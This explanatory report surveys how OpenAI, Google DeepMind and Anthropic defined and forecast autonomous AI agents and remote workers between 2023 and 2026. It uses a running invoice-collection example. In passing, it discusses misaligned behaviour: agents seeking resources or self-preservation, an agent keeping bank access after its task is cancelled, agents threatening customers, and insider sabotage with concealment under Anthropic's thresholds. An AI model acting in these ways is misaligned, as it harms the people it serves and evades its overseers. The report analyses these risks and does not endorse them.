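# Frontier AI developers' roadmaps towards autonomous agents and drop-in remote workers, 2023 to 2026

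## What is a drop-in remote worker, and when is an AI system goal-directed?

A drop-in remote worker is an AI system that can take over a remote employee's accounts, tools and tasks and do the job without the firm reorganising around it. No such system existed in 2023, when the best-known AI products were chatbots, which answer a typed question and wait for the next one. Over the following three years, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their competitors turned to agents, which they market as coworkers. Agents operate software, work through tasks with many steps and, in the newest products, keep working between conversations.

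A system that does a job has to aim, in some sense, at the job's results, and safety researchers have long worried about machines that do this. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues warned in *Discovering Agents* (2022) that goal-directed behaviour can become pathological outside the conditions its designers anticipated, and that such a system may seek resources or its own preservation because these help with so many goals. How goal-directed a useful remote worker must be, and whether the companies want more than that, depend on how "drop-in remote worker" and "goal-directed" are defined.

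The running example is the ordinary office task of collecting money from customers who bought a firm's goods on credit and have not paid. Accountants call the total owed to the firm "receivables".

### From language model to agent

A large language model takes in text and produces text. A clerk can paste a customer's details into a chatbot and get back a reminder letter, but the clerk still has to find the overdue invoice, send the letter and check a week later whether the customer has paid.

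An agent takes over those steps as well, though people disagree about which systems count as agents. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition and compared two developers' versions. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic describes systems in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". OpenAI's version stresses delegation, while Anthropic's stresses the model's control over how it works. Both fit a plainer description, in which an agent is an AI system that repeatedly chooses and takes actions, seeing the result of each one before it chooses the next.

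Bolin (2026), an engineer at OpenAI, described one such loop in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which covers the company's coding agent, Codex. The software around the model, known as the harness, first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools (a command line, a web search, a planning tool), a note on which files the agent may change and when it must ask permission, and finally the user's request. The model then either writes a message to the user or requests a tool, such as a command to read a file. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. One user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds. The loop stops when the model writes a message to the user without requesting another tool.

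In this design, the model keeps no record between rounds. It relies on what is in the prompt, which has a maximum length called the context window. When a Codex session grows past a set threshold, the software replaces the history with a shorter version, a step called compaction. The loop stops after the final message and doesn't resume until somebody types again. An agent that starts work unprompted needs an additional mechanism to trigger it.

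For the invoices, the harness would offer the accounting system and email as tools, or give the agent a screen, mouse and keyboard to use as a person does. The model requests the list of overdue invoices, then the correspondence with the first customer. The correspondence shows that the customer disputes the quantity delivered, so the model requests the delivery note next, although nobody programmed that order of steps.

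### Aschenbrenner's remote worker

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known description of a drop-in remote worker in June 2024, in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. By AGI, artificial general intelligence, he meant a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He thought that limits in the products of the time kept models from using all their abilities, and he called removing those limits "unhobbling". In his view, three changes would turn the chatbot into a coworker.

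The first was onboarding. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to a smart new hire who arrived five minutes ago and has read none of the company's documents or message history. He expected long context windows to provide this background. These windows had already grown from about 2,000 tokens (fragments of words) in GPT-3 to more than a million in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The next step was to give a model more computation at the time of use, so that it could work on a problem for longer before answering. Aschenbrenner treated tokens as words of inner monologue and assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. At that rate, the few hundred tokens that GPT-4 could use coherently equal a few minutes of work. A few hundred thousand tokens equal about a working week, and millions equal several months. He guessed that a small amount of reinforcement learning,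 which is training that strengthens behaviour that scores well, might teach a model to correct its errors, make plans and search for alternatives.

The last change was full access to a computer, so that the system could join video calls, message colleagues, read shared documents and use the firm's own applications. Aschenbrenner expected the three changes together to produce an agent that a company could onboard like a human hire and that could work independently for the equivalent of weeks to complete a large project. He thought something like it would exist by 2027.

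Of the three, Aschenbrenner's argument depended most on the extra computation and gave the least support for it. A budget of millions of tokens helps only if the model stays on task, and he wrote that the models of mid-2024 strayed or got stuck after a while. He proposed a remedy only tentatively. He also acknowledged that unhobbling might fall short and produce only expert chatbots.

"Drop-in" is an economic claim that a firm can use the system without first reorganising work around it. Aschenbrenner expected weaker systems to require "tons of schlep", his term for the tedious work of changing workflows and building infrastructure around them. A firm that uses a weaker model to process invoices, for example, must export the ledger in a format the model can handle, write rules for which cases go to a person, and assign staff to deal with the exceptions. A drop-in worker would get a login,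 the same handover notes as any new clerk, and a manager. An agent that does well on every separate task is still not drop-in if the firm has to rebuild its records before the agent can start. Because firms reorganise slowly, Aschenbrenner thought they might still be integrating weaker systems when drop-in workers arrived, in which case part of the economic gain would come suddenly.

As Aschenbrenner describes it, a drop-in remote worker gets its projects from other people. It must be able to carry them out independently, over weeks if necessary, but it doesn't have to decide what is worth doing.

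### Four properties that come apart

Discussions of "more agentic" AI tend to conflate four things. Generality is the range of tasks one system can do. Autonomy is how much it does without a person directing or approving each step. Task length is how long the work would take a skilled human, and a model's time horizon is the longest task it can complete at a stated success rate. A system is goal-directed if it chooses actions because they bring about an outcome, and adjusts them when circumstances change to still achieve that outcome.

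Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, scored four systems on scales from 0 to 5. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, scored 3 for autonomy and 1 for generality. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 2 and 3, and a Waymo self-driving car scored 4 and 2, making the car the most autonomous of the three but less general than the chatbot. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assessed with tools, had the same generality score as ChatGPT-3.5 without tools, but scored higher on autonomy and on the complexity of the goals it could handle. The scores are the two researchers' own judgements and the models are now old, but it is hard to dispute the broad pattern that a more autonomous system is not always more general.

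An agent's autonomy depends partly on how people configure it. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a survey of 177,000 agent tools, attributes autonomy to this configuration rather than to the tools an agent can access. For example, a company could set the same invoice agent to ask a clerk before every email or to send forty overnight without asking.

Goal-directedness is harder to define. Kenton and colleagues proposed testing whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit passes, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails, because it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

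The worked example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but it slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the probability that the cheese is on the right changes to 0.1, the odds swap. A goal-directed mouse that has learned of the change then goes left, while one that still goes right was only following a habit.

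A thermostat fails the test too. If the heater were rewired to cool the room, the thermostat would go on switching it as before. The thermostat and its design process together pass, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues reached the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, whose behaviour is fixed once training ends. A language model's internal settings usually stay fixed after training as well, but the agent loop makes it harder to classify, because each tool result enters the prompt and can affect the next action. If an email to a customer bounces, for example, the agent can look for a phone number. Experiments are needed to find out how far this flexibility extends.

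Goal-directedness also differs from competence. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, defined it as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities for a given goal, and measured it as

GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of capabilities − random score).

The goal-directedness score measures how fully a system uses the abilities it has, so a weak system that does its best gets 1 and a strong one that acts at random gets 0. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using height measurements that contained random error. The researchers tested how accurately each model could estimate a height on its own, then used the results to simulate how tall a tower it could have built. Most of the eight models did worse than their abilities allowed, often because they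 took too few measurements, and prompts meant to motivate them helped only somewhat. The tests date from spring 2025 and exclude reasoning models, which kept making up the environment's replies, so the scores don't show how goal-directed the agents of 2026 are. Even so, an agent can have an ability and not use it. For example, an invoice agent may know how to find a missing delivery note but not look for it.

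Some researchers doubt that goal-directedness is an objective property that one can measure. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that a score for goal-directedness measures only how well a formal model fits a system. According to *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), one can describe any system with outputs as if it had a goal, so picking out the meaningful cases requires a further principle, such as whether the description is useful. This seems right, and it is a reason to say in advance what one is testing. For example, a tester could define the system as the model and its harness, excluding the staff, name money collected as the outcome, and then block the usual route to it to see whether the system's behaviour changes. The result is relative to those choices, but anyone can repeat the test.

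### Three grades of goal-directedness

An agent can pass such a test regardless of where its goal came from or when the goal ends. The lowest grade is completing an assigned task, such as "collect these twelve invoices by Friday". The agent may need ingenuity, but the task has an end, and the loop that Bolin describes fits it well. Computer scientists call this an achievement goal.

A standing assignment such as "keep receivables low" has no end point. It describes a condition to preserve, which the same literature calls a maintenance goal. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) distinguishes reactive from proactive ways of pursuing such a goal. A reactive robot refuels when its fuel drops below a threshold, while a proactive one avoids letting its fuel get that low. Similarly, a reactive invoice agent would chase customers once the total owed passes some limit, while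 a proactive one would check a buyer's credit before the sale or propose shorter payment terms.

The second grade leaves much more to interpretation. An agent could keep receivables low by refusing to sell on credit, writing off good debts or threatening customers, and the manager wants none of these. Everitt and colleagues use the term partial goal-directedness for pursuing a goal when the end does not justify all means, such as making money but not by fraud. A firm hiring a remote worker wants partial goal-directedness, with the worker pursuing the outcome hard but within limits that nobody wrote down in full.

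At the third grade, a system pursues outcomes that nobody assigned. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) distinguishes autonomy in means, where someone else sets the goal, from autonomy in ends, where the system generates its own. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put the ability to generate goals without bound at the top of their scale of goal complexity. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists current systems' difficulty in pursuing self-directed objectives among the gaps still to close.

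In practice, it can be hard to tell whether an agent is pursuing something as a means or as an end, because any capable agent sets itself subgoals. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of octopuses that learn to benefit from hunting alongside fish and might then make finding fish a goal in itself. When an invoice agent asks for access to the firm's bank records, the access is a means of completing its assignment. If the manager cancels the assignment and the agent still works to keep the access, the access has become an end. Cancelling the assignment is therefore a useful test, though an agent can also do harm by pursuing a subgoal that it would have dropped after the cancellation.

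The table rates four ways of handling the invoices on all of these scales. One of them, a fixed script, emails the same template every Monday to each customer who is thirty days late. It keeps doing this even if the emails start landing in spam folders and payments slow down.

| System | Generality | Autonomy | Length of task | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that drafts reminders | High | Low: a clerk does everything outside the chat | Minutes | Slight: it sees no results from its letters |
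| Fixed script | Minimal | High: it runs unattended | Seconds, repeated indefinitely | None without its programmer |
| Agent told to collect twelve invoices | High | Depends on its permissions | Hours or days | First grade: an assigned task |
| Agent told to "keep receivables low" | High | High, or the assignment has little point | Open-ended | Second grade: a standing assignment |

No row requires the third grade, in which a system chooses its own ends, and a firm buying help with its invoices has no obvious use for it. Evidence can help answer two remaining questions about the developers. The first is whether they seek only the first two grades. If they wanted the third, they would probably announce, train for or sell systems that choose their own ends. The second is whether they can get the first two grades without the third, since some researchers expect systems that are useful on long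 tasks to be more broadly goal-directed as well. That depends on what capable agents do when someone cancels their task, or when doing something nobody asked for would make the task easier to complete.

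## How do the developers' staged levels define progress towards AGI?

A developer that wanted AI systems to choose their own goals would probably count that as progress on the scale it uses to track itself. Google DeepMind published its scale as a grid in 2023. OpenAI showed its staff a five-level scale in 2024 and set two dated targets in 2025. Over the same period, Anthropic wrote thresholds at which its models would need stronger safeguards. All three companies describe something close to a remote worker, but they disagree about whether letting it run unsupervised counts as progress.

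### DeepMind's grid

Definitions of AGI vary widely, so *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine of them before proposing its own measure, which separates performance from generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, and generality is the range of tasks it can do to that standard. The resulting table has six levels of performance and two columns for generality.

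| Level | Threshold | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
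| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None yet (artificial superintelligence) |

A system must reach a level's threshold on most non-physical tasks to earn that level in the general column. Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT, as of September 2023, Competent at writing short essays and simple code but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, so they rated it Emerging AGI overall. A Competent AGI would have to do most desk work, such as chasing unpaid invoices, at least as well as the median trained practitioner.

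Nobody can apply these thresholds strictly, because Morris and colleagues supplied no test. They left open which tasks count and what share of them a system must pass, guessing only that the share would be very high but below 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, found that the link between levels and percentiles needs to be specified further and that DeepMind has no set procedure for revising either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to having only two columns, narrow and general, and proposed five levels of generality instead. Their objection has some force for office agents, since a system that handled all of a firm's bookkeeping and correspondence but nothing else would be hard to call either narrow or general.

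The grid rates what a system could do, whether or not anybody uses it, because Morris and colleagues didn't want laws or social resistance to decide whether something counts as AGI. A drop-in remote worker has to meet a different standard, because its selling point is that a firm can put it to work with little effort. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 Expert, for example, but acknowledged that it might be only Competent in practice, because most users found it too hard to write good prompts. A system could likewise be a Competent AGI and still need a great deal of the integration work that Aschenbrenner calls "schlep".

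Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, from 0 (no AI) to 5. At level 1 the AI is a tool, like a grammar checker that a clerk runs over a reminder letter. At level 2 it is a consultant that takes on a substantial task when asked, such as summarising a disputed account. At level 3 it is a collaborator that settles goals and tasks with the clerk as an equal. At level 4 it is an expert that leads the work while the clerk gives guidance or handles a few cases. At level 5 it is an agent that runs the whole collection process by itself.

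Morris and colleagues expected greater capability to "unlock" higher levels of autonomy, though people would not have to use them. For example, a driving instructor may want to teach in a car with no automation even when fully self-driving cars are widely available. They estimated that an Emerging AGI would probably be capable enough to act as a consultant, whereas a fully autonomous agent would probably require a Virtuoso AGI or a superintelligence.

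As part of DeepMind's definition of level 5, the system acts as people would wish without constant oversight and consults them when it should. This assumes that somebody has solved misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Yet DeepMind also lists misalignment as a risk that arrives at this level, along with the concentration of power. Anthropic's co-founder Clark (2023), in *Import AI 348*, singled out the same two as the big risks of the top level. Developers have since come to use "agent" much more loosely, for products that stop to ask permission and often need correcting, and many of these would sit well below DeepMind's level 5.

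### OpenAI's ladder and its Charter

OpenAI's executives drew up a scale with agents in the middle. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving*, they presented it at a staff meeting in July 2024. It has five levels:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate but no tools.
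3. Agents, which can spend several days taking actions for a user.
4. Innovators, which can come up with new innovations.
5. Organizations, which can do the work of a whole organisation.

The executives told staff that OpenAI was at level 1 and close to level 2. A spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg that the company had shared the scale, but OpenAI declined to say more, according to Quartz. OpenAI planned to show the levels to investors and might still change them after feedback, so they are better evidence of its leaders' thinking in mid-2024 than of a fixed plan.

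Even the short descriptions of the levels differ. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* quoted an OpenAI document that Bloomberg had reproduced, which describes agents as "systems that can take actions" and innovators as AI that can "aid in invention". A chatbot that books a table takes an action, but it doesn't work for several days. Similarly, many programs have aided inventors without inventing anything. Depending on the wording, a system could have reached level 3 within months of the meeting or might still be short of it.

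David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, objected soon afterwards that the upper levels describe superintelligence, although reports presented the scale as one of "human-level" AI. He used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as a mind that greatly outperforms the best human minds across very many domains. Bostrom distinguishes three kinds, which are superior through speed, through quality, or through combining many smaller intelligences. Manheim thought a doctoral-level reasoner running at machine speed might already qualify on speed, an innovator might qualify on quality, and an AI organisation would fit the combined kind.

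The objection is strongest for the Organizations level, since no single person can do the work of a large firm. It is weaker for the lower levels, because a system can solve basic problems quickly without outperforming the best minds, and can aid in invention without being superhuman. Manheim himself acknowledged that OpenAI might mean systems only as capable as human organisations.

He also doubted that the levels come in order, and he seems right about this. People without doctorates run grocery shops and taxi companies, so acting for days or coordinating with others doesn't obviously depend on doctoral-level reasoning. An AI might do the work of an organisation without innovating, or innovate without being able to work alone for days. If so, the five levels are different uses of AI, and a company could reach them in almost any order.

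Goldman (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* that the five levels do not include AGI, OpenAI's stated goal. The omission mattered commercially because, at the time, OpenAI's board had the power to decide when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences did not cover such a system. Leaving AGI off the scale let OpenAI report progress without saying how near that decision was.

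OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues matched this definition to their Virtuoso level, but objected that some abilities that belong to intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no clear economic value. They also objected that a definition based on economic value implies that somebody has to deploy the system to realise that value.

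They also differ from the Charter on autonomy. A system that outperformed 99% of skilled adults at nearly everything, but acted only when a person told it to, would be a Virtuoso AGI on the grid but would not meet the Charter's definition. It is unclear, though, how much OpenAI meant by "autonomous". When co-founders Brockman and Sutskever restated the definition in *The OpenAI Mission*, they wrote "automated systems", which could describe software that does exactly what its users assign.

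### The research intern and the AI researcher

By late 2025 OpenAI was setting narrower goals with dates. In a livestream that October, chief executive Sam Altman said it was plausible that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*.

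OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern, the company's first target, as a system that can "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", which must include some tasks "that would take a skilled researcher a few days". On 6 September 2026 OpenAI declared this target met, "according to our measurements". The system due by March 2028 is one that can "work under human supervision to further progress on deep learning and alignment", and so enable repeated improvements.

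OpenAI's definition of the intern is easy to satisfy in some respects. OpenAI set no required success rate, and it used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded. "Human direction" also allows for a lot of help, and over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* concluded that people decide what needs doing and agents take on bounded pieces of it. That is a real product and probably a useful one, but a manager would expect more independence from a human intern by the end of a summer internship.

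The step from intern to researcher is larger than the job titles suggest. An intern gets well-defined tasks, so goal-directedness on assigned tasks is enough. The researcher's goal, to "further progress on deep learning", is open-ended, like "keep receivables low", and somebody has to work out which experiments would serve it. OpenAI wrote that its people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. It didn't say how many of those decisions would pass to the automated researcher.

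The new targets also changed the goal. The software developer Willison (2026) suggested that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, had become OpenAI's "new AGI". OpenAI presented the intern as a step in that direction, but said that rapid self-improvement was not necessarily an outcome to pursue and that it did not yet know how to get all the way there safely. Its chief scientist said at the same time that he hoped the industry would slow down (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

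### Anthropic's remote worker as a danger mark

Anthropic treated an automated junior researcher as a reason for caution. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules, ties safeguards to what its models can do. In October 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for AI that could either replace an entry-level remote researcher or dramatically speed up AI development, and in March 2025 it split this into two thresholds. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets the lower one, AI R&D-4, at the point where a model could do the whole job of an "entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at Anthropic. Such a model would be very nearly a drop-in remote worker.

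If a model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have needed security strong enough to keep criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing it. The company would also have had to write an "affirmative case", a document identifying the most pressing risks from models that pursue misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them to an acceptable level. As an early warning, Anthropic tested whether a model could do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks by itself. If the model couldn't, Anthropic could rule out that it had reached the full threshold.

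Anthropic's main worry about such a worker was that it could sabotage the company from the inside. An AI that does a junior researcher's job needs the same access to code and experiments as a junior researcher, and it could use that access to do harm.

By early 2026 the threshold had become hard to apply. On 10 February Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Given that doubt, Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

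Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from July, sets a much higher threshold for automated research. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automated research and the trend points to still greater acceleration.

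"Doubling" means two years of progress in one. Suppose that AI developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and get three times as much out of each unit of it. Effective scale then grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9 a year. At double the rate, it would grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81 a year. Anthropic compares any speed-up with the fastest progress it has seen sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. The threshold would not be met if AI only kept progress steady while other sources of improvement ran out.

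Anthropic moved its concern about the untrustworthy insider to a separate threshold. This threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for "autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge", enough to make catastrophic sabotage plausible. Anthropic expects it to apply first to systems used widely within AI companies. The threshold does not require a system to be able to do any particular job.

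The timing invites suspicion, because Anthropic dropped the entry-level threshold just as it was losing the ability to rule out that its models had reached it. Anthropic said it rewrote the policy because a developer acting alone cannot keep the industry's total risk low and may only let less careful competitors set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the old policy committed the company to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready. In the new policy, the strictest measures are recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow if others do not. One argument for the change is that the insider threshold depends on a model's access and conduct, which bear on sabotage more directly than whether the model could replace a junior employee.

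### Is autonomy an achievement or a choice?

Progress on OpenAI's scale requires autonomy. A laboratory with an outstanding question-answering system would stay at level 2 until the system could act for days at a time, which gives staff and investors a reason to want autonomy even where a more closely supervised system would do the job. DeepMind's grid leaves the degree of autonomy to whoever deploys the system, so the same laboratory could in principle reach the Virtuoso level while people approved every step.

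The two designs are closer in practice than this suggests. DeepMind's autonomy levels also rise from 0 to 5, and Morris and colleagues expected them to rise with capability. Automating some work loses its value if a person has to supervise it closely. If a clerk has to check each of the several hundred steps in a collection, the firm might as well have the clerk do it. A developer that sells labour therefore has reason to raise autonomy whichever scale it uses.

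A system does not reach a higher level on OpenAI's or DeepMind's scale by choosing its own goals. OpenAI's agents act for a user, and its innovators and organisations could also serve goals that people set. An AI organisation would have to interpret a broad purpose over a long time, but the published descriptions don't say who would choose that purpose. DeepMind's collaborator comes closest to choosing its own goals, since it helps to settle them with a person.

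Morris and colleagues were wary of broad goals even when a person sets them. One of the nine definitions they reviewed came from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who proposed giving an AI $100,000 and asking it to make $1 million within several months. They liked the test's realism but warned that aiming only at profit could introduce alignment risks. An AI given that target has much freedom in how to reach it, including in ways its owner would forbid.

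### One product on every scale

OpenAI's coding agents, such as Codex, fall at very different levels on these scales. By mid-August 2026, the company's median researcher by agent usage was using more than $600 worth of them a day at public prices. The placements below are rough judgements based on that internal use.

| Scale | Placement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's grid | Narrow, Competent or higher | Coding is one family of tasks, and no agreed test gives a percentile |
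| DeepMind's autonomy scale | Levels 2 to 4 | Depends on how much a researcher delegates |
| OpenAI's five levels | Level 3 on the loose wording, unproven on the strict one | The agents take actions, but "several days" is a higher bar |
| OpenAI's Charter | Not AGI | Research code is a small part of economically valuable work |
| Research intern | Met | OpenAI's own measurements |
| Anthropic's former AI R&D-4 | Not crossed | People still steer much of the work |
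| Anthropic's 2026 mark for automated research | Not crossed | The agents don't replace the research staff |
| Anthropic's 2026 mark for misaligned systems | Possibly crossed | Heavy reliance inside an AI company, with the capacity for sabotage in question |

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring time differently. Bloomberg's description of level 3 refers to days that the agent itself spends working, while OpenAI's intern target refers to tasks that would take a person days, which software may finish in an hour. Meeting the intern target therefore doesn't show that an agent can stay on course for several days, which a firm would need from a worker that waits for customers to reply and then follows up.

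A system could also qualify as OpenAI's intern without qualifying as Anthropic's entry-level researcher, although the two sound similar. OpenAI's intern has to complete well-defined tasks under direction, while Anthropic's old threshold required full automation of the job, including the poorly defined parts. One company could therefore announce in good faith that it had built an intern while another, using the same evidence, reported that its danger threshold was still some way off.

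The threshold for misaligned systems is the hardest to judge from a record of completed tasks. OpenAI's heavy use of the agents satisfies the part about reliance, but the rest depends on whether they could carry out sabotage and conceal it. A system that is still an "intern" by every measure of skill could cross that threshold if the company using it gave it enough access.

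## What have the developers said they are building, and did it arrive?

In May 2023 Sam Altman told the US Senate that OpenAI's best model was a tool, and by February 2026 the company was selling what it called "AI coworkers". In the years between, the leaders of the big developers made many public statements about agents, several of which gave dates. Few of the statements included a way to check whether they had come true, and the most modest has been the most accurate. Agents that do hours of useful work on a computer did arrive, mostly in software development and later than OpenAI's boldest forecast implied.

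### "A tool, not a creature"

Altman testified two months after OpenAI released GPT-4. When Senator Richard Blumenthal asked him about AI's effect on jobs, Altman replied that people should think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature" and that its users had a great deal of control over it. He also called GPT-4 and similar systems "good at doing tasks, not jobs" (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

Altman's distinction between tasks and jobs was a fair description of GPT-4 in 2023. The model could do a task such as writing a reminder letter, but a clerk still had to do the rest of the job of keeping on top of a firm's unpaid invoices. Altman blurred the distinction almost at once by adding that GPT-4 would entirely automate some jobs away. Both remarks can be true only if some jobs amount to little more than one task repeated.

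After OpenAI gave ChatGPT plug-ins, outside developers had already built AutoGPT, a program that could access the internet directly and write its own code. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and industry critic who testified beside Altman, brought up the program because he thought it might create security problems that nobody could predict. He also thought that the AI of 2023 couldn't really plan, and suggested that AGI might be 50 years away.

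After the hearing, reporters asked Altman how soon AI might become self-aware. He said it was important to keep calling AI a tool because it was "so tempting to anthropomorphize it", according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman speaks after congressional hearing on AI*. He was commenting on how people should talk about AI and made no promise about what OpenAI would build, so the company didn't break a commitment by later building AI coworkers.

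OpenAI took a small step towards agents in November 2023, when it introduced "GPTs", versions of ChatGPT that anyone could tailor to a purpose, at its first developer conference. Search Engine Journal's *Live Blog* listed a lesson planner for elementary school teachers among the examples and described the launch as the first step in a gradual deployment. Visible Alpha's *OpenAI DevDay with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* called GPTs "precursors to agents". *Generative AI as Development Platform* reported that Altman said in his keynote that the gradual approach was the best way to address the safety challenges of AI.

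Agents did follow, but the GPTs seem to deserve little credit for that. A lesson-planning GPT, like any chatbot, responds only when a teacher asks it for a lesson. The longer context windows and new programming interfaces announced at the same conference look more like precursors of today's agents, because developers could use them to build applications that respond to changing conditions.

### Amodei's smart employee

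A year later, in October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a much fuller description of an AI worker in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The essay is mainly about what AI might do for health, poverty and government, but it first defines "powerful AI", a term Amodei preferred to AGI. Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It would have all the interfaces available to a person working remotely, including text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and internet access. People could give it tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and it would complete them autonomously "in the way a smart employee would", asking for clarification when it needed to. Its developer could run millions of copies, each perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a human.

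Amodei thought this could come as early as 2026, though he added that it might take much longer.

The smart employee in the definition takes tasks from somebody else, so it pursues goals only within its assignments. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei gave the AI a more senior role. He imagined a virtual biologist that does everything biologists do, including inventing new methods and telling people which experiments to run, as the head of a laboratory tells graduate students. People would still give it a very broad standing assignment, such as curing a disease, but the system would decide nearly everything about how to carry it out.

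Amodei also listed things that would slow such a system down however intelligent it was: cells grow at their own speed, some data doesn't exist yet, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits are slow to change. The same limits apply to routine office work. An agent a hundred times faster than a clerk can write to every late-paying customer within a minute, but it still has to wait for their replies. Amodei's claim that AI could compress a great deal of progress into a few years therefore depends on how much of the work is waiting.

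In January 2026 Amodei repeated the definition word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the risks of AI. He thought powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away", but that it could also be considerably further off. His earliest date had moved from 2026 to 2027, so it was about as far away as it had been fifteen months before. Nothing in the first essay turned out to be false, because "could come as early as" is consistent with almost any outcome. The second essay is somewhat easier to test, because Amodei also wrote that there was a decent chance of powerful AI within one to two years and a very strong chance within the next few. If nothing like it exists by about 2030, he will have been wrong.

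### The year agents were to join the workforce

Altman made his best-known forecast in "Reflections", a blog post that NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* dates to 6 January 2025. He wrote that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and that they would materially change companies' output. Soon afterwards, according to Newport's *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said he expected ChatGPT to go from being very smart to doing things in the real world for people, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms.

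Changing a company's output is a much bigger task than booking a hotel room, and the coverage made Altman's forecast sound more ambitious still. NDTV summarised him as expecting agents that set goals as well as complete tasks with little human involvement. Altman did not mention agents setting goals in his sentence about the workforce, and people who join a workforce ordinarily get their goals from an employer.

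In the same post, Altman said he was confident that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". Meanwhile, hints from OpenAI employees had led some enthusiasts to conclude that the company had already built AGI. Two weeks after the post, Fortune (2025) reported that Altman was asking these enthusiasts to lower their expectations.

Amodei made a similar promise that month at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He said Anthropic was working on a "virtual collaborator", which he described as "an assistant in your workplace that you use personally". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO expects major AI breakthrough, plans to launch "virtual collaborators"* lists duties including writing and testing code, deploying it to a test environment, talking to coworkers and writing design documents. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* adds opening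 Google Docs and using Slack. At a Davos dinner held by TIME, Amodei predicted that virtual collaborators would operate "a lot like a co-worker" and said people would need to ask whether the collaborators were safe or "wreaking havoc".

This promise is more useful than Altman's because it lists duties. It is much easier to check whether an agent writes design documents than whether it has joined the workforce.

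### Altman's junior engineer

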